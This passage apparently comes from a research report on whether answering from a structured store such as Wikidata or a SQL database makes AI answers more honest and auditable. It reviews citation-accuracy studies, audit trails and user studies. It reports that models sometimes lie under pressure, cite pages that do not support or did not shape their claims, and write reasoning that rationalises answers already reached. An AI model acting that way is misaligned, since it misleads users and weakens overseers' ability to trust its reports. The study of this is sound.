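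To test whether an explicit store makes a model more honest, researchers would need a database with correct answers to some questions, wrong answers to others and no answers to the rest. Some empty results should come from missing facts and some from faulty queries. They would also need both neutral questions and questions that reward a false answer, since a model that is honest on the first kind may not be honest on the second.

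The hardest part is establishing what the model takes to be true. Reading a database record may change its answer, so asking it beforehand isn't enough. Researchers would have to repeat MASK's neutral questions with the same record in the prompt and compare those answers with what the model asserts under pressure. Measuring the model's internal state could provide a second check. Researchers could also use the log of tool calls to check whether the model had looked up what it claimed to.

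Each response would then get separate scores for accuracy, abstention, faithfulness and honesty. If a store reduced lying from 30% to 25% of responses, researchers would need about 1,250 questions in each setup to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or fewer if they compared the setups question by question. MASK already has 1,500 examples, so it is large enough for such a test.

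## Are answers from a structured store easier to audit?

An answer from a database is easier to audit than one a language model writes from memory or from cited web pages. The software can keep the exact query and the rows it returned, and anyone with access can run the query again. But a person still has to judge whether the query matches what the user asked. The few experiments on this suggest that even people who know SQL often miss a mismatch.

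### Three kinds of audit

Someone who gets a sales figure from a chatbot may want to check that one figure. If it is wrong, the developer will want to find the cause. A regulator may want to inspect everything the system could rely on before anyone uses it. The three tasks call for different work depending on where the answer came from:

| Task | Closed-book answer | Text with citations | Logged query |
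|---|---|---|---|
| Check one answer | Look for a source from scratch | Read the cited page | Compare the query with the question and the answer with the rows |
| Find the cause of an error | Rephrase the question and guess | See whether search or reading failed, if a log lists every page retrieved | See which step failed |
| Inspect everything the system may rely on | Not possible at present | Search the documents | Query the store, but not the model's weights |

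### One answer, link by link

*Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues, 2021) uses the entry for the painter Diego Velázquez to show how Wikidata stores references. Each statement and each reference has its own node in the graph, so one reference can support several statements. In Velázquez's entry, a reference to the Spanish Biographical Dictionary supports the dates of both his birth and his death.

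A query can follow the links from the painter to the reference. In the notation that Nwachukwu and colleagues explain, with names in place of property numbers, it looks like this:

```
SELECT ?date ?source WHERE {
  wd:Q297     p:date_of_birth      ?statement .
  ?statement  ps:date_of_birth     ?date .
  ?statement  prov:wasDerivedFrom  ?reference .
  ?reference  pr:stated_in         ?source .
}
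```

The first line of the pattern links the painter to the statement, the second links the statement to its value, the third links the statement to its reference, and the fourth links the reference to the source. A shorter query that links the painter directly to the date would return no reference.

If the query returned June 6, 1599, the audit trail would be:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | When was Diego Velázquez born? |
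| Query | The date of birth of Q297, with its source |
| Returned row | June 6, 1599; Spanish Biographical Dictionary |
| Wikidata statement | (Q297, date of birth, June 6, 1599), with a reference to the dictionary |
| Final sentence | Diego Velázquez was born on June 6, 1599, according to the Spanish Biographical Dictionary. |

Software can confirm some of the links between these steps, but others need judgment:

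| Link | What has to be true | Can software confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Question to query | The user meant this person and wanted this fact | No |
| Query to row | The query returns this row | Yes, by running it again on the same copy of the data |
| Row to statement | Wikidata contains the statement and the reference | Yes |
| Statement to source | The dictionary gives this date of birth | Sometimes |
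| Row to sentence | The sentence reports the row correctly | Partly: it can match the date but not judge the wording |

The first link matters most because an error there leaves all the others intact. Diego Velázquez was the name of both the painter and the Spanish conquistador who became the first governor of Cuba. If the user was reading about Cuba and the system chose the painter, the query, row, reference and sentence would all agree, but the answer would be about the wrong man. Automatic rule checks would not catch the error, since both men have dates of birth.

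The last two links can fail more subtly. June 6, 1599 is the date of the painter's baptism, and his exact date of birth is unknown. If the dictionary says "baptized", it doesn't support the statement. The final sentence is also too strong, because the model's only evidence is that Wikidata cites the dictionary. "According to Wikidata, which cites the Spanish Biographical Dictionary" would be more accurate.

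When an answer combines many facts, as a count or an average does, the returned row doesn't show which facts went into it. *GraphRAGProv* (2026) describes a system that rewrites each query so that it also computes how the answer follows from individual facts. The system works on graphs that a language model extracts from text, and it links every fact to the exact words it came from. The model must quote its evidence, and ordinary software then looks for the quotation in the source. Someone may still need to judge whether the quotation supports the fact. For example, "Borhane Alaouié is a Lebanese film director" becomes a triple about nationality, although the sentence doesn't contain the word "nationality".

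### How good are Wikidata's references?

Amaral and colleagues sampled a random fifth of Wikidata and found that 77% of the statements had at least one reference. *RQSS*, which describes a scoring system for Wikidata's references, puts the share at more than 73%, and *Reference statistics in Wikidata topical subsets* at about 68%. All three figures are several years old. Wikimedia Deutschland began work on a monthly measure in 2026, according to the Wikimedia Phabricator task *Reference Completeness of Wikidata's Data*, which lists no result.

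A reference is useful only if it supports the statement. Amaral and colleagues had scripts and paid online workers check 2,310 references in six languages. About 92% supported their statements, and 67% came from sources that the researchers considered authoritative. The result depended heavily on how the reference identified its source:

| What the reference gives | Share that supported the statement |
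|---|---|
| Link to a Wikipedia page | 98% |
| Direct web address | 90% |
| Only the name of a source, such as a database or book | 26% |

An audit query should retrieve the source's web address as well as its name. Links to Wikipedia are less reassuring than they look, since Wikidata's guidelines recommend primary sources and Wikipedia is not one. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) examined 1,500 Wikipedia articles about people and found that about 27% of the claims in the main text had no support in the cited sources that software could read.

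Many of Wikidata's references are easier for programs to check than for people. In another sample, about 68% of the web addresses returned JSON, a data format meant for software. Scripts could check 71% of the references in the English sample, where many led to databases of biology and scientific papers, but only 8% in the Dutch sample, where most led to museums, archives and similar institutions.

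These averages may not describe Wikidata today. In 2021, more than half of the sources named in references were archives or indexes of scientific papers, and Wikimedia has since moved its records of scholarly articles to a separate graph. Multiplying the share of statements that have a reference by the share of references that hold up also wouldn't reliably give the share of statements with a sound reference, because some references serve far more statements than others. One reference, to an astronomy catalog, was attached to more than 1.5 million statements.

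A missing reference doesn't make a statement false. Kang and colleagues found no supporting passage for most of the correct facts their system added, and they conclude that textual support is evidence of where a fact came from, not of whether it is correct.

### How often do generated citations support the text?

A model that answers from memory can supply a reference when asked. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports on 24,518 such requests. In 30.9% of cases the model named a real paper with at least one correct identifier, and in 12.0% it named a real paper but gave no identifier that led to it. In 55.4% the researchers' search could not find the title. Only about half of the verifiable references listed the right authors. These figures average over models of different ages, so the best current ones may do better. Even a genuine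 reference doesn't show where the model learned the fact, because the weights don't record which document the fact came from.

Models that search the web usually cite pages that exist. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports in answer to 130 questions. Software opened each cited page, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. Four of the 11 leading commercial models show the pattern:

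| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |

More searching made the citations worse. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models lose track of which source contained what.

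The scoring was strict, which probably lowered these figures. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every preceding sentence in the passage that had no citation of its own. The judge also counted a claim as unsupported when its support was uncertain. Longer reports may have more sentences without their own citations, which could explain part of the decline as searching increased.

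Results from other tests vary too widely to support a single error rate. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that 40–68% of citations from AI search engines were accurate, and at most 79% of those from research agents, which search many times before writing a report. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that DRBench, a 2025 benchmark, put citation accuracy at 78% for OpenAI's research agent and 94% for Claude with search. In the paper's own tests, 3–13% of cited web addresses were made up. None of these figures covers the leading models of late 2026.

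Of Wikidata's references with a direct web address, 90% support the statement, which appears better than most of these systems' citations. The comparison is loose because a Wikidata statement is short and simple, while a sentence in a research report may combine several claims.

### A correct citation may not be the real source

A page can support a claim even though the model wrote the claim from memory and looked for a citation afterward. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if three conditions hold:

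- The cited document was among those the model received.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document influenced what the model wrote.

If a model can answer from its training alone that Berlin is the capital of Germany, a citation to a page containing that fact doesn't show whether the model used the page.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 2024 model trained to give cited answers. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a document, such as "Emperor penguin", added each to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random one, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

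This suggests that the model chose some citations by matching words. It is weaker evidence that more than half of its ordinary citations were unfaithful, because a relevant document with the answer added may look like reasonable support. The experiment also tested only one model, which is now old.

A query log shows that the database returned a row, but the model may have written its answer from memory anyway. A developer can test this by changing the value in a copy of the database and asking again. If the answer stays the same, the model isn't relying on the row. Software can avoid the problem by displaying the returned rows directly instead of having the model report them.

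### Can people spot a wrong query?

WikiSP relies on its users to notice when a query doesn't match their question. Few researchers have tested how well people do this. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) ran the closest test with a recent language model in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*. They asked 20 people who knew SQL to answer 12 questions each from the BIRD benchmark. Ten wrote their queries by hand, and the other ten used a commercial tool in which GPT-4o wrote a query that they could read and edit.

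| | By hand | With GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 64% | 46% |
| Wrong answers with a plausible result | 22% | 28% |
| Right answers per hour | 4.2 | 4.6 |

The difference in accuracy could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08), and excluding one session in which the tool kept timing out narrows it to 14 points. The tool made people faster but not more accurate, so the two groups produced right answers at about the same rate.

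One question was how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people using the tool submitted a query that matched any name containing "Adam", so it also counted authors with the surname Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. These users could read SQL and see the query, but nothing in the result suggested an error. In the sessions with usable audio, people's positive remarks about their progress did not reliably predict whether their answer was right. The study graded only the final submissions, so it doesn't show how many wrong queries people caught and fixed.

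*Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) reports an experiment in which 26 people, from novices to experienced users, tried to repair queries that older models had written incorrectly. They fixed 73% of the easy queries, 30% of the hard ones, and 56% overall. They knew to look for errors, but people who use a chatbot at work have no such warning and would probably miss more.

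The same experiment compared editing the SQL directly with three kinds of help. People fixed 55% of queries by direct editing, 56% with a step-by-step explanation in plain language, 60% with a diagram and 53% with a chatbot. These differences could easily be chance. Still, half the participants ranked the explanations as most useful, and novices used them in 86% of the cases where they were available, compared with 53% for experts. Most found the explanations helpful for finding errors, but about half said they didn't help with repairs.

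A better design may help users more. Ipeirotis and Zheng describe an earlier study of SQLucid, a tool that links an editable plain-language explanation to the matching parts of the query. In a test with 30 people, users completed 85% of tasks correctly with SQLucid, compared with 67% and 56% with two older tools. SQLucid also narrowed the gap between novices and experts.

For the question about Adam, an explanation might read, "Count authors whose name contains 'Adam' anywhere." A reader who knows no SQL could see the mistake. But a language model writing the explanation may restate the question instead of describing the query, which would hide the error. Software that builds the explanation from the query by fixed rules avoids this problem.

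### When a source raises trust more than accuracy

A visible source can make people check less. The share of answers that are wrong and that the user accepts is

accepted errors = error rate × (1 − share of answers checked × share of errors a check catches)

Suppose a system without sources gets 20% of its answers wrong. Its users check 60% of the answers, and a check catches 80% of errors, so they accept wrong answers to about 10% of their questions. Now suppose that adding a database lowers the error rate to 12%, but users trust the new answers so much that they check only 10% of them. If checks still catch 80% of errors, users accept wrong answers to about 11% of their questions, even though the system makes fewer errors.

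These numbers are invented, and it is unclear whether people relax this much. Wallat and colleagues argue that unfaithful citations lead to misplaced trust, but they didn't test this and call for research on how citations affect users. Few experiments seem to measure whether people catch a wrong answer with a convincing citation. SQLucid's users were more accurate and more confident, rating their confidence at 6.4 out of 7, compared with 5.3 and 3.8 for the older tools. These averages don't show how confident people were in their wrong answers.

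People who check only superficially are most clearly at risk of being misled. In the test by Onweller and colleagues, every link from GPT-5.4 worked and 94% led to a page on the right topic, but about half of those pages didn't support the claim. Someone who opened the link and skimmed the page would usually be reassured. A database result such as "39 authors" can mislead in the same way because it looks like an official count.

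### Inspecting the whole store

A structured store has its clearest advantage when an auditor wants to inspect everything in it. Amaral and colleagues could check 196 million statements for references because a program only had to follow links. Software that does the same for a collection of documents must first divide the text into separate claims, and it may make mistakes in doing so.

Nwachukwu and colleagues show how such an inspection can lead to a score for each Wikidata entry:

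score = (references attached + different references used) / (2 × number of statements)

The score can't exceed 1, and references that only attribute a fact to a Wikimedia project don't count. If an entry has ten statements and eight references, or four not counting repeats, its score is (8 + 4) / 20 = 0.6. An editor can use the score to find poorly sourced entries, though it doesn't measure whether the sources support the statements.

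An auditor can't inspect the facts in a model's weights the way they can inspect records in a structured store. They can ask the model thousands of questions, but there is no list of its stored facts to compare the answers with. This is still true when the model is connected to a clean database.

### What a log leaves out

Logs make it much easier to find the cause of an error. Xu et al. and Liu et al. could sort their systems' failures by cause because the entities, properties and conditions are explicit in each query. A developer who knows the cause can improve the entity linker or correct the stored fact.

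Citations in generated text are a poor substitute for a log of what the model retrieved. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited 13.3% of the search results it retrieved and Claude 19.9%. The user can't tell whether any of the uncited pages influenced or contradicted the answer.

Even a full log of queries can leave out a decision that affects the answer. The SPINACH agent receives at most eight items and four properties from each search, and only the first and last five rows of a long result. When it opens an item, a separate call to the model first removes the statements that seem irrelevant to the question. If that call removes the property needed to answer the question, the agent's later steps will still look sensible. The log needs to keep both the full and the shortened results so that an auditor can see what the agent never received.

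A log also doesn't show why the model chose one lookup over another. The SPINACH agent's notes on its next steps are generated text and may not describe what determined the choice. Wallat and colleagues cite research which found that some models rely heavily on their written reasoning to reach an answer, while others mostly produce it to fit an answer they have already reached.

A record of tool calls can show that a model didn't check a claim without showing why. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Qwen3-32B made 33 unsupported claims without looking for evidence. When it later received evidence against those claims, it corrected all 33, and when it received a response with no information, it changed none, so it could evidently use the evidence once it had it.
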